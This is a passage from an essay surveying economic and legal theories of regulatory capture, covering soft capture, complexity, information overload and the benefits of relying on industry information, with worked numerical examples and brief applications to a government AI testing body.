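A government that suspects soft capture has three options. It can do without the regulator and rely on what it already knows. It can keep paying the regulator's fee, accept that the information in the reports comes from the firm, and trust them less. Or it can change how it pays the regulator, so that honest work becomes worth the effort.

Under the second option, the government has to pay 0.2 for a report that cost nobody anything, because the firm sends one only if the regulator might otherwise produce a signal of its own. If the government paid less, the regulator would no longer find it worthwhile to do so when the firm sent nothing. The firm would know this and send nothing, since any information about its costs reduces a low-cost firm's rent.

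For the third option, the government must reward accuracy that it can't observe directly. The firm's choice of contract reveals whether its cost was low or high, so the government can pay the regulator a bonus whenever the regulator's signal was right. In the example, a regulator that does the work is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for one that copies, so working raises the chance of a bonus by only 10 percentage points. The bonus must therefore be 2.0 to make an effort of 0.2 worthwhile. The regulator earns it 90% of the time, so the government expects to pay 1.8.

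| Government's choice | Accuracy of the signal | Expected pay to the regulator | Low-cost firm's rent | Government's net gain over having no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | none | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Tolerate soft capture | 0.8 | 0.2 | 14.75 | 0.36 |
| Pay for honest work | 0.9 | 1.8 | 9.89 | −0.02 |

The honest signal is worth 1.78, slightly less than the 1.8 it costs, so the government does best by tolerating soft capture. Agrell and Gautier's equation for the payment for honest work gives 2.0 in the example, and they describe it as the expected payment. In the later version of the model, as Pflüger restates it, the corresponding quantity is the bonus, and the expected payment is that bonus multiplied by the regulator's accuracy, which gives 1.8. Tolerating soft capture is better for the government at either cost.

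In general, leaving bribes aside, the bonus is the cost of producing the regulator's signal divided by the difference in accuracy between that signal and the firm's. If the firm's signal is nearly as good, the regulator is rarely caught copying it, so the bonus has to be very large. Agrell and Gautier conclude that the government tolerates soft capture when the firm's signal is accurate enough to be worth the fee and the regulator's is not sufficiently more accurate to justify the bonus.

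Once the bonus has persuaded the regulator to produce its own signal, a low-cost firm has a reason to bribe it to go back to copying. In the example, the firm would pay up to 0.89, so the bonus must be larger still to outweigh that offer. If half of every bribe reached the regulator and the rest was spent on concealing it, the bonus would have to more than double. A government that tried to stamp out soft capture could therefore create a motive for the older kind of capture, through bribery.

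The case for tolerance is less robust in the revised version that Agrell and Gautier (2017) published as *A Theory of Soft Capture*. As Pflüger describes this version, the firm sometimes offers a report that is no better than a coin toss and otherwise leaves the regulator to do the work. Suppose it offers the worthless report in one case out of four. The average accuracy is again 0.8, but honest work now costs the government 0.45 instead of 1.8. Accepting the worthless report lowers the regulator's chance of being right from 0.9 to 0.5, so a bonus of 0.5 is enough to make it refuse. The government would net 1.33 by paying for honest work and 0.36 by tolerating capture, so it would pay. With these numbers, it would tolerate soft capture only if the firm offered the worthless report in less than about 3% of cases.

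Pflüger points out that a firm able to choose would rather supply a mediocre report every time than a worthless one occasionally, because mediocrity costs more to prevent. The 2010 version is therefore the better guide to a firm that plans carefully. The difference between the versions still matters when applying the theory, because the same average loss of accuracy can cost little or a great deal to correct.

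### The regulator's competence as a threat

So far the accuracy of the firm's report has been fixed, but Agrell and Gautier also consider what happens if the firm can choose it. The firm wants the government to know as little as possible, but if its report is too poor, the government will prefer to pay for honest work. The firm therefore makes its report just accurate enough to prevent that, and the accuracy needed depends on how good the regulator's own work would be.

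In the example, ignoring bribes, a firm facing a regulator with an accuracy of 0.9 must offer a signal with an accuracy of about 0.78. If the regulator's accuracy rose to 0.94 at the same cost, the firm would have to offer about 0.86, and the government's net gain would rise from 0.26 to 0.94, even though the regulator would do no work in either case. A regulator with an accuracy of 0.8 would be worth employing if copying were impossible, but the firm can offer it a signal with an accuracy of, say, 0.6, which is too poor to be worth the fee. Honest work would also cost more than it was worth, so the government would do without the regulator and the low-cost firm would keep its full rent of 17.

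Agrell and Gautier infer that governments should give regulators real expertise even when they expect those regulators to rely on industry reports. Critics therefore can't judge an agency's analysts only by how many original studies they produce. If an agency never contradicts the firm, the reports alone would not show whether the agency is idle or the firm is sending better information because the agency could contradict it.

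But the threat is credible only if the regulator can gather its own evidence without the firm's consent, which a government AI tester with only voluntary access, such as AISI, cannot do. In this model, a developer free to refuse access would never disclose anything. Developers often do give government testers access, so they must have reasons that the model leaves out, such as wanting to find faults before release or to stay on good terms with the government.

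### How much depends on the assumptions

Tolerating capture is sensible only if the government knows roughly how often it happens and how accurate the firm's signals usually are. Pflüger concedes that a real government has at best a vague idea of how often capture happens. In the example, a government that mistakes the firm's accuracy for the regulator's would do better with no regulator.

It is also unclear why the firm's signal should be accurate. Agrell and Gautier assume that the firm can influence how reliable its report is, through its methods and data, but can't choose what the report concludes. If it could, a low-cost firm would always report "high cost", and the report would be worthless. The model therefore suits technical studies that follow a recognised method better than it suits a firm's bare assertions about itself, which would be cheap talk.

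Agrell and Gautier's fee per report loosely represents career pressure on regulators, whose salaries don't work quite that way. Politicians demand rules by a certain date, and officials who fail to deliver damage their careers. A short deadline then has the same effect as making effort more burdensome. They add that a regulator who adopts the firm's figures is safer from the firm's objections and appeals. As support, they cite Leaver's research on American state utility commissions, which suggests that firms earn higher rents when commissioners serve short terms. But Leaver attributed this pattern to commissioners' fear that an aggrieved firm would expose their mistakes. The evidence fits both explanations, so it doesn't favour soft capture over Leaver's.

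The looser reading weakens the third option more than the second. Governments seldom pay officials a bonus for each estimate that proves correct, so in practice they may never compare the cost of honest work with its value. Officials also care about more than effort, and Pflüger supposes that a regulator dislikes passing off the firm's work as its own. A moderate dislike is enough to reverse the result. If it is worth more than the 0.2 that copying saves, soft capture never starts. If it is worth 0.1, the regulator still copies when paid by the report, but the bonus needed for honest work falls by half, to 1.0, and the government would rather pay that than tolerate copying.

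Agrell and Gautier also make the regulator the government's only source, so the firm can't lobby ministers directly and no rival can contradict it. They mention an earlier model by Austen-Smith and Wright in which two opposed groups inform a politician, who can check their claims at a cost. Having more than one source may discourage distortion. But rivals don't always help. Pflüger cites a result of Laffont and Tirole's in which environmentalists and a polluting firm compete for influence over a regulator. Both want the government to stay uninformed, for different reasons, and their competition increases the firm's rent.

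The assumption that copying can't be detected is the hardest to defend. Pflüger relaxes it by letting the government hire an auditor who can sometimes tell whether the regulator did its job, though not what the firm's true cost is. Suppose the auditor catches half of all copied reports, each audit costs 1, and the government can fine the regulator 2. If the government audits one report in five, the expected fine for copying is 0.2, which cancels what the regulator saves by copying. Honest work would then cost the government 0.4, including the regulator's fee, compared with 1.8 under the bonus. But the fine is ten times the regulator's fee, and Agrell and Gautier assume that the regulator can never end up paying the government. Dismissal can replace part of the fine if the job pays more than the effort it takes, and Pflüger finds that this deterrent works better the longer the government expects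 to keep the same regulator. The calculation leaves out any sympathy that a long-serving regulator might develop for the firm.

In Agrell and Gautier's European examples, the industry's role was visible without an audit. Swedish politicians could see that the trade association had developed the repayment scheme, and anyone could see that the grid operators were drafting the grid code. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006), who also find that it can be best to allow some bribery, conclude that fighting corruption should start with making information hard, meaning difficult to distort. But knowing where a report came from does not show how much better an independent one would have been. A Swedish minister who rejected the industry's scheme would still have needed someone who could work out fair repayments for 180 different networks.

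## The complexity view: ignorance and overload shift decisions towards the firm

A softly captured regulator could find out more but prefers to save the effort. On the complexity view, even a hard-working regulator ends up close to the firm's position if the industry is complicated enough. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist, has modelled regulators who know too little, while Wendy Wagner, a law professor, has described regulators who receive more than they can read. Neither argument requires officials to change their minds about what is good for the public. By contrast, *Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) models capture as a shift in the policy-maker's own preferences that the industry spends resources to bring about.

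### Learning only by watching the firm

McCarty's *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013) begins with the debate over financial reform after the 2007 crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the large banks or separate their investment business from ordinary banking. Their opponents wanted the government to do little more than stop taxpayers paying for failed firms. The middle course, which the Dodd-Frank reform bill reflected, kept the basic structure of the industry and gave agencies more capacity and power to monitor it, on the assumption that they could come to understand it.

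In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), McCarty models a field in which this is very hard. A legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm, and the firm decides how much to invest in regulating itself. The agency can learn what different policies would do only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself, and it bases its regulation on what it learns. A field is complex, in this sense, when the firm holds most of the knowledge about each policy's effects.

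McCarty's main result is that outcomes move towards the firm's preferences as policy becomes more complex. An example much simpler than his model shows one way this can happen. Suppose the firm wants strictness to be 0.25 lower than the danger, on the scale used earlier. It offers the agency a safety programme. The agency can see how far the programme falls short of what it wants, but doesn't understand the programme well enough to change it. The agency must either accept the whole programme or write its own rule by guesswork.

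In a simple field, the agency might know the danger to within a range 0.2 wide. A guess at the midpoint would typically miss by about 0.06, so the agency would reject any programme that fell short by more than that. If the range were 0.5 wide, it would accept a shortfall of up to 0.14. If the agency knew nothing, its guesses would typically miss by 0.29, so it would accept a programme that gave the firm all of the 0.25 it wanted. The agency would have made the right choice in each case, without being deceived.

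In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book that contains McCarty's chapter, Wallach reports that firms in the model earn "expertise rents". These resemble the information rent in the soft-capture model, except that here the firm's reward can be a more favourable policy.

### Why a firm might invest less in safety

McCarty's second result is that a firm invests less in self-regulation when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will expropriate the knowledge the investment produces. If the firm pays to find out that a safeguard works, the agency can learn this by watching and then use the discovery to impose a policy the firm dislikes.

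Suppose a safety programme would cost a firm 6 to develop and save it 10 in accident costs. An agency that shared the firm's aims would leave the programme alone, and the firm would gain 4. A stricter agency would toughen the programme if it understood it, costing the firm another 5. If the firm were sure this would happen, it would not develop the programme, because it would lose 1. If the agency had a probability *p* of understanding the programme, the firm would expect to gain 4 − 5*p* and would go ahead as long as *p* was below 0.8.

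Suppose the original programme is worth 8 to the public and the tougher version 14. A strict agency that understands such programmes seven times in ten secures an average benefit of 12.2, compared with 8 from a friendly agency. If the strict agency understands them nine times in ten, the firm never develops the programme and the benefit falls to zero. The agency could promise not to toughen the programme, but the firm would find that hard to believe. Once the programme existed, the tougher version would add 6 in public benefit and cost the firm 5, so even an agency that cared about the firm's costs would want to impose it.

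Wallach reports, as a possible implication of McCarty's model, that a legislature might therefore prefer an agency sympathetic to the firms it regulates. An outsider would probably suspect capture, even if the legislature chose the agency for the public's benefit. The same reasoning also gives industry a convenient argument, because any firm can warn that stricter oversight would make it stop looking for safeguards, and an agency that learns only from the firm can't easily check the warning. In the example, the fear of expropriation matters only because the programme barely pays for itself. If it saved the firm 20 in accidents, the firm would develop it however strict the agency was.

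AISI also learns about safeguards from the developers who built them. But AISI can't impose rules, so developers have less to fear from it, unless it passes what it learns to a body that can impose them.

### When it is better to let the firm decide

A regulator that can't get a straight answer from the firm could let the firm decide instead. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) showed that a principal facing a better-informed agent does better to delegate the decision than to ask for advice, as long as their disagreement is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

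In the cheap-talk example, the firm wants strictness to be 0.1 lower than the danger, and the regulator's expected squared error is 0.031 if it listens to the firm. If the firm decides, strictness is always 0.1 too low, so the squared error is only 0.010. If they disagree by 0.3, letting the firm decide gives an error of 0.090. The regulator would then do better to ignore the firm and choose 0.5 every time, which gives an expected error of 0.083.

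| How much lower the firm wants strictness | Regulator decides blind | Regulator listens, then decides | Firm decides | Firm decides, above a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Small disagreements between the regulator and the firm do much more harm when the regulator decides after listening to the firm than when it lets the firm decide. Halving the disagreement from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the error from letting the firm decide to a quarter of its earlier size, but cuts the error from listening only to about half, because the firm still can't credibly say anything precise.

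Complexity matters because it increases the regulator's uncertainty. If the regulator already knew the danger to within a range 0.2 wide, guessing the midpoint would give an error of 0.003, and letting a firm with a disagreement of 0.1 decide would give about three times that. Letting the firm decide beats guessing when the disagreement is less than about 0.29 times the width of the range, so a regulator that knows less should be willing to accept more bias.

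A rational regulator that listens to a biased firm is right on average, but if it lets the firm decide, the decisions are too lenient by the same amount every time. The regulator knowingly accepts this leniency because the firm's decisions are closer to the right ones than its own would be. Dependence on a firm can therefore make regulation systematically lenient even when nobody has misled the regulator.

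The last column of the table shows that the regulator needn't give up all control. It can set a minimum strictness and let the firm choose anything above it. In this example, the best minimum equals the size of the disagreement. With a disagreement of 0.3, the firm then chooses the minimum for every product with a danger below 0.6, and the error falls to 0.054, well below that of deciding blind. (The column for unrestricted choice assumes that the firm may set strictness below zero, for instance by removing protections that already exist. Forbidding this would by itself reduce the 0.090 to 0.072.)

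Many agencies instead let the firm make a proposal and keep the right to reject it. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the disagreement is extreme. A firm that expects a veto shapes its proposals to win approval, so they again reveal less of what it knows. An agency that can only approve or refuse a product gains nothing from formally handing over the decision, because the firm will recommend the answer it prefers, and an agency that follows the recommendation is already letting the firm decide.

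A third party can change whether a principal should delegate a decision or keep it and listen to advice. Dessein identifies cases in which the principal does best by giving the decision to an intermediary. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears from a junior official only through a senior one biased in the opposite direction. The senior official's filtering can make the junior's advice more informative, and the minister can then do better by listening than by handing over the decision.

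All these figures assume that the firm knows the danger exactly. Wallach objects to a similar assumption in McCarty's chapter, that firms fully understand the social costs of their behaviour. He also doubts that anyone can learn accurately what a regulation will do just by spending enough money. With a disagreement of 0.25, a perfectly informed firm's decision gives an error of 0.063. If the firm's estimates of danger were typically off by 0.15, the error would rise to 0.085, and the regulator would do better to guess. The case for deferring to firms is therefore weakest in new industries, where the firms may not understand the dangers either.

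Deference of this kind hardly counts as capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because a firm that simply knows more than its regulator has not deliberately directed policy. If the regulator has judged correctly, the public is also better off than if the regulator had decided alone. In Wallach's summary, McCarty's model implies that a weaker form of capture may still let industry get its way even where this strict definition is not met.

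### Too much information

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes the opposite problem. She argues that a group can gain control of a regulation by supplying more information than others have the resources to process, which she calls information capture. Her term mostly concerns excess information, whereas informational capture in the broader sense also covers firms that tell the regulator too little. Her main examples are the pollution and toxics rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

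When an American agency makes such a rule, the law requires it to consider all the comments it receives. The law doesn't limit how much anyone may send, or make senders pay for the time the agency spends reading it. Over the life of a rule, a well-funded group can write letters, hold meetings, file comments, petition for reconsideration and sue. A party that leaves an argument out of its comments may be unable to raise it in court later, so a careful lawyer documents every conceivable objection and backs them with the threat of a lawsuit. Wagner finds that court rulings also encourage agencies to compile too much information.

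Wagner traces the problem to "filter failure", a term she takes from the writer Clay Shirky. Most institutions give people a reason to sort and shorten what they say. Appeal courts limit the length of written arguments, trial judges can exclude evidence that would waste time, and academics who want readers have to make themselves understood. Administrative law has almost no such filters. In the 1970s, reformers who wanted to end private deals between officials and insiders won open records and wider rights to participate. A flood of information followed, which she blames on the failure to make participants process what they submit rather than on openness itself.

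A group with little money is likely to give up first. Suppose a rule depends on ten issues, and a firm raises 200, including those ten. If each takes five hours to assess, an environmental group with 100 hours of expert time can examine only 20. If it can't tell in advance which ones matter, it will examine, on average, only one of the ten. If the firm had been limited to 20 issues, the group could have examined them all. Technical detail also makes it harder for the group to explain to donors what is at stake, so it may drop out before the rule is finished.

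The group's absence makes the agency's work harder, because an opponent's criticism would have shown which of the firm's points deserved attention. The agency is left with a lopsided record and with threats of litigation that come mostly from industry. Wagner thinks this pressure probably affects some of the officials' choices, and cites her own study of air-toxics rules. Under time pressure, even officials who believe in their agency's mission may be relieved to let industry write the rule. This comes close to soft capture, because the flood of information increases the effort that officials save by relying on the firm.

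According to Wagner, information capture can happen even if officials are determined to resist it and the dominant group isn't trying to manipulate anyone. A firm may send thousands of pages only because its lawyers want to protect its right to appeal. The effect on the rule might be the same as if the firm had set out to manipulate the agency.

Wagner's argument also weakens the idea that a regulator can protect itself by assuming the worst about a firm that stays silent. A firm that submits everything has not stayed silent, but it may have disclosed a damaging test result on page 4,000, where nobody has read it.

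Under Wagner's proposed reforms, courts would defer more to an agency's rule if a balanced range of groups had taken part in making it. A party that had dominated every stage and then sued would face a strong presumption against its case. Where some interests had no effective voice, the government could appoint advocates for them or subsidise their participation. She would also require participants to filter what they submit.

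Two further proposals would change how agencies develop rules. A small team of agency analysts could write a first draft without contact with interest groups or concern about lawsuits, subject only to neutral review. Regulators could also set competing firms against one another, giving them a reason to pick out the useful facts from the mass of detail.

### Objections from a practising lawyer

Howard Learner, who runs a public-interest environmental law group in the American Midwest, accepts most of Wagner's diagnosis. But in *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Learner (2011) thinks Wagner treats agencies too much like umpires who weigh the arguments of competing parties. Many agencies exist to protect the public, and firms already have every incentive to argue their own side. On this view, an agency that hears only from industry still has a duty to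 make the public's case itself.

He also thinks agencies are less helpless than she suggests. Trial judges control large cases by limiting the exchange of documents and directing the parties to the main issues, and agencies could train their staff to manage rulemaking in a similar way. This would probably help agencies put the important points first, but they would still have to consider everything they receive, whereas a judge can exclude material.

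Learner points out that the internet has made information cheaper to obtain. In the 1980s and 1990s, consumer groups often had to fight utilities for financial reports that anyone can now download. Cheaper access addresses only part of Wagner's complaint, because a group that gets a document for free must still pay someone to read it.

Wagner describes poorly funded groups facing a dominant industry. Learner's best evidence against her account is that industries often want different things, so these groups can ally with some of them. Environmental groups have joined makers of pollution-control equipment in seeking stricter mercury limits for coal plants. Owners of nuclear plants and the natural gas industry, which compete with coal, have supported stronger limits on its emissions. A group with a rich ally can afford expert help, and the ally knows the technology. But such alliances depend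 on some other industry standing to profit from the stricter rule. Learner implicitly concedes this when he notes that the gas industry's position may be reversed when the subject is fracking.

He most strongly supports paid advocates and subsidies, because American states have used both for years. Michigan and Wisconsin help consumer and environmental groups pay for lawyers and expert witnesses in utility cases, and several other states have official consumer advocates. He finds the proposal on judicial review intriguing but slow. Courts would need a way to measure whether participation was balanced, and Wagner herself doubts that Congress would pass the necessary law.

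Learner rejects the isolated drafting team. He doubts that truly neutral experts exist, and thinks the secrecy would probably break open-government laws. His objection also points to a tension in Wagner's programme, because most of her reforms try to bring more participants into rulemaking, while this one begins by excluding them all.

### Lacking information and being unable to process it

Weber's *Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture* (2012) combines parts of both arguments. He writes that financial regulators, like everyone else, can process only so much information, and that the gap between what they know and what they need to know had widened over two decades. They therefore turn to the banks for information and risk a "complexity capture" that can affect even public-spirited officials. More funding would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

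One of Weber's examples is the "living will", a plan for winding up a large bank in an orderly way if it fails. Lawmakers doubted that regulators could impose effective plans on such complicated firms, so the banks prepare their own. Weber thinks that if regulators refused to rely on the industry, they would have to write ever more detailed rules that might be arbitrary. He would rather have lawmakers simplify the parts of finance that most need protection.

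Weber and McCarty differ over what complexity is. In McCarty's model, the firm has the knowledge that the agency lacks. Weber argues that modern financial markets may be unpredictable by nature, in which case the banks may not understand the risks either. A regulator that deferred to them would then adopt their bias and gain little expertise.

McCarty's regulator lacks information, while Wagner's has it but can't process it. If a firm opened all its files, McCarty's agency could learn what its policies would do. Wagner's agency would have more to read, and the groups that might have helped it would find it even harder to keep up. Extra analysts would help Wagner's agency immediately, but would help McCarty's only if they could learn something that the firm's own efforts had not revealed.

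A firm can also cause both problems at once by sending the regulator more documents than it can read while withholding the one that matters. Wagner counts both secrecy and excess information among the burdens that firms impose on others. A law requiring the firm to disclose everything would produce the missing document, but the regulator might never find it unless the law also required the firm to identify it.

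## The case for relying on industry information

Some scholars think regulators should rely on firms for information more willingly than warnings about capture suggest, because a regulator that keeps firms at a distance has to guess at things the firms already know. These scholars accept that firms slant what they say, but believe a competent regulator still learns more from them than it could find out alone.

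### Close relationships that help

In *The Benefits of Capture*, Reiss (2012) calls "capture" a "boo-word" that ends discussion. Once a critic applies it to an agency, people presume the agency's decisions are bad. But other research recommends collaboration between agencies and firms, and Reiss argues that the two literatures largely describe the same relationships. Whether an observer calls a relationship "capture" or "collaboration" depends on how close it is or how things turned out.

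Reiss argues that firms have information nobody else has and share it more readily with a friendly regulator. They can also warn the regulator about side effects it hasn't foreseen. Willing compliance, she says, costs less than forced compliance and can work better. She wants critics to compare a close relationship between regulators and industry with the realistic alternatives, including an adversarial one, which has its own drawbacks.

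Reiss's main example is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since 1975 it has waived penalties for airlines and their staff who report safety problems. The waiver generally excludes criminal behaviour and problems that an airline reveals because it expects an inspection. In 2001 the FAA also promised not to release the reports under the freedom-of-information law. A cynic could say that the airlines had won immunity from their regulator. But the FAA gained information that previously had no channel, and one researcher put the total at about 900,000 reports. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the 1960s, but Reiss concedes that she can't attribute the decline to the reports, because many other things changed too.

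The FAA's closeness to airlines has also been dangerous. In 2007 many Southwest Airlines planes turned out to breach a safety directive, and some had fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently warned of the cracks as early as 2003. The agency did not act, because its principal maintenance inspector was close to the airline's senior managers. FAA staff even told the airline when inspections were coming, which they should have kept to themselves. The reporting programmes differed in that the FAA received information it lacked, under published limits.

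Reiss considers when closeness helps to be an empirical question that researchers have neglected, though the work she reviews offers some clues. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that both sides gain when closeness replaces evasion with real compliance and punishment with flexible enforcement. Makkai and Braithwaite, who studied Australian nursing homes, distinguish sympathy for an industry's problems from identification with the industry and from lax enforcement. An inspector can understand a nursing home's difficulties and still enforce the rules. Shapiro and Steinzor found that industry influence is strongest where the subject is technical and the public pays little attention. Those are also the areas where outsiders are least able to tell whether a close relationship helps.

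Reiss and capture theorists disagree partly because they define capture differently. She defines it by intentional influence and leaves open whether the result harms the public. Carpenter and Moss don't count a relationship that improves the rules as capture, so under their definition capture can't be beneficial. Both sides agree that closeness between regulators and industry proves nothing by itself. Reiss argues that regulators who are friendly with industry learn more, but that doesn't show whether they will use what they learn against it.

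### Why a firm pays for evidence

Some useful information doesn't exist until someone pays to produce it. Tai, in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, argues that an industry produces more of this information when it can influence the regulator's decision. Most proposed remedies for capture try to insulate the regulator, either by restricting the industry's activities or by weakening their effect. Both approaches can give the industry less reason to pay for a costly study. Tai therefore includes in the public interest both how closely a rule matches what the public wants and how good the information behind it is.

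Suppose, for example, that the public's loss from a rule is the square of its bias, measured in points of strictness, plus an error due to ignorance. That error is 9 if nobody studies the problem and 1 if the industry does. The study costs the industry $5 million. If officials are open to persuasion, the industry can use the study and its lobbying to make the rule 2 points more lenient. At $3 million per point, this is worth $6 million to the industry, so it pays for the study. The public's loss is then 4 from the bias plus 1 from the remaining ignorance, or 5.

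If officials refuse to listen to the industry, the rule is unbiased, but nobody does the study and the public's loss is 9. Halving the industry's influence is no better, because a one-point shift in the rule is worth less to the industry than the study costs, so the study still isn't done. In this example, the public gains from industry influence as long as it shifts the rule by less than about 2.8 points. With a shift of 3 points, the public's loss would be 10, which is more than the loss without the study.

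Tai proposes keeping the industry's influence but changing the starting point, an approach he calls harnessing. If the rule starts 2 points too strict, the industry still does the study, but its influence brings the rule back to what the public wants, and the loss falls to 1. The starting point needn't be exact. If it were 1 or 3 points too strict, the loss would be only 2. A government could create this initial bias by appointing regulators who are tougher on the industry than the public is, or by passing a "hammer" provision, a default rule that takes effect if the agency misses a deadline.

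Tai's evidence comes from rulemaking by two American financial regulators and a 1984 hazardous-waste law. In these cases, when the starting point was further from what the industry wanted, the industry provided more information and liked the final rule less. He also finds signs that earlier attempts to weaken industry influence, such as negotiated rulemaking, led to less information.

Tai's advice is nearly the opposite of the case for a friendly agency drawn from McCarty's model, because the two arguments differ on whom the missing information would help. In the argument from McCarty's model, a strict agency could use a firm's discovery against it. In Tai's argument, the evidence helps the industry soften a rule, so a strict default encourages research. That default gives firms a reason to show that a rule costs too much, but little reason to look for new dangers.

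### Wagner's reply to Tai

Wagner (2016), in *Holding Tight to the Reigns in Harnessing Industry Influence*, accepts the logic but doubts it would work so neatly in practice. Her first objection is that the information may have little value. Much of what firms submit is unpublished and hard to verify, and an agency short of time or wary of a lawsuit may accept it anyway. She cites a review of twelve regulations in which initial cost estimates were at least double the actual costs for eleven. For an American workplace limit on vinyl chloride, estimates exceeded $1 billion, but the cost was $228–278 million according to a later survey.

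An industry can also fight a strict rule without producing evidence, by lobbying Congress or the president or by challenging the rule's legality in court. If the industry in the example persuades Congress to remove the 2 extra points, the rule is unbiased but still uninformed, and the public's loss is 9, the same as under insulation. If the industry produces no study and the strict rule survives, the loss rises to 13. Harnessing can therefore do worse than insulation if the industry doesn't respond with research.

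A firm may withhold a study that would persuade a regulator its chemical is only mildly harmful, because people suing the firm could use the same study to show that the chemical does harm. In other cases the evidence cannot be obtained. If nobody can establish a safe level of exposure for children, a rule that will be relaxed only once industry proves one may stay too strict.

Wagner also worries that an agency may start out tough but still end up favouring the industry if it hears from no one else. Tai points to a 2014 rule on money-market funds whose explanatory text was much longer after a tough opening proposal. Wagner replies that a long, complicated explanation may be a sign of a worse rule. As in her earlier work on filter failure, she doubts that more text means better information.

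She concludes that harnessing needs several conditions:

- The industry must have better access to the relevant information than anyone else.
- The information must be valuable to both the industry and society.
- It must be unlikely to emerge without an added incentive.
- Sharing it must be the industry's best way of reducing the cost of regulation.
- The agency must have a cheap and effective way to check it.

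The last condition is hardest to meet where the agency depends on the firm most.

Wagner thinks harnessing may work better in enforcement than in rulemaking. When a power plant's pollution monitor breaks, American regulators assume emissions were close to the worst possible until the monitor works again. This applies the earlier advice about silent firms in a case where the regulator knows the data should exist.

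### Letting a stricter agency hear the evidence

Political leaders usually rely on agencies because agencies know things that leaders don't. Tai (2013) argues in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* that leaders who can understand a firm's evidence perfectly well may still have reason to rely on an agency, because they can get better evidence when an agency more demanding than they are stands between them and the firm.

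In his drug approval example, a new drug is equally likely to work or not. Congress values a correct refusal at 3, a correct approval at 2, and a mistake at 0. If it refused every drug, it would score 1.5 on average. If it followed a trial that is right with probability *g*, it would score 2.5*g*, so it is willing to follow any trial that is right at least 60% of the time. More accurate trials cost more, so a company that wants approval whether or not the drug works will provide one that is right exactly 60% of the time. Congress follows the trial and still scores 1.5, so it gains nothing from the evidence, just as the regulator gained nothing from the slanted test in the earlier example of product approval.

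Suppose instead that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides, and values a correct refusal at 4 and a correct approval at 1. It could score 2 by refusing everything, so it will follow a trial only if the trial is right at least 80% of the time. If the company supplies an 80% trial, Congress scores 2 by its own standards. Congress has gained by giving the decision to officials more cautious than itself. Congress couldn't get the same result by announcing an 80% standard, because if a company arrived with a 65% trial, Congress would do better to follow it than to refuse.

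The agency can be too cautious. In this example, the drug is approved half the time however accurate the trial is, so the company will never spend more than half of what approval is worth on a trial. If meeting the standard costs more than that, the company won't run one, and Congress will be back at 1.5.

Alternatively, Congress could keep the final decision but hear only from the FDA, which would withhold any evidence below its own standard. Tai points out that an agency can serve the public by releasing only results favourable to companies, or none at all, even though either pattern would look like capture to an outsider. He also expects ethics rules for officials to work better against capture than compulsory disclosure. In the example, disclosure would show Congress the 60% trial and remove the company's reason to do better.

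All this depends on the agency being stricter than the politicians. If the industry has persuaded the agency to accept a 60% trial too, Congress gains nothing. The model also assumes that a company can withhold its results, or how much work went into them, but can't misrepresent either. That assumption failed in a case Coglianese and colleagues recount, in which Eli Lilly applied to sell the drug Oraflex without disclosing deaths overseas. A high standard of proof didn't help, because the regulator couldn't tell that the deaths had been left out. The drug had reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States by the time the company had pleaded guilty and withdrawn it.

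### Getting firms to reveal what hurts them

A regulator also needs facts that would make its rules stricter. Coglianese and colleagues use a simple game to show how firms can end up disclosing them. Suppose two firms each earn 10 if neither discloses. If only firm B discloses, it earns 11 and firm A earns 0. If only A discloses, A earns 8 and B earns 0. If both disclose, A earns 4 and B earns 6. B does better by disclosing whatever A does, so A should disclose too and earn 4 instead of 0. If B earned only 9 from disclosing alone, both firms could stay silent. A regulator could then get B to disclose by making disclosure worth 2 more to B.

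In the 1970s, makers of aerosol products opposed a ban on propellants that damage the ozone layer. S. C. Johnson had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and used the harmful ones in only a few of its products. When it announced that it would stop using them altogether, it showed officials that a ban was feasible.

Regulators can look for firms or employees who already have a reason to talk, or they can create a reason. Coglianese and colleagues rate six methods by how well each serves these two purposes, based on their own judgement rather than measurement.

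| Method | Example | Finding those willing to talk | Giving others a reason to talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make approval depend on disclosure | Trial data for a new drug | Medium | Low |
| Compel reports or access | Studies of toxic chemicals | Low | High |
| Reward disclosure | Fewer inspections for firms with strong safety records | Low | High |
| Make voluntary requests | Surveys of water suppliers | High | Low |
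| Use formal hearings, comments and committees | Aviation advisory committee | Medium | Low |
| Talk informally | A phone call to a trade association | High | High |

Legal powers to demand information have limited effect, because the regulator must know what to ask for and can seldom prove that an answer is incomplete. American law requires companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their studies of toxic substances. Yet when the EPA offered an amnesty for past failures to do so, companies produced 11,000 old studies that they hadn't disclosed. Some companies said that the law had been unclear.

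Informal contact gets the highest ratings because it takes little effort and is private. A firm that helps a regulator may face retribution from the rest of its industry, so it is more likely to talk if its rivals won't find out. Coglianese and colleagues therefore think open-record rules can make firms say less. Such rules also make agencies publish information about their plans that they could otherwise trade for something useful. In support, Coglianese and colleagues cite William West's study of sixteen rules that agencies changed before issuing them. New facts from public comments substantially influenced only one, while "informal political processes" changed fourteen. This shows the weakness of formal comments, but political pressure may have changed the fourteen rules without giving regulators any new information.

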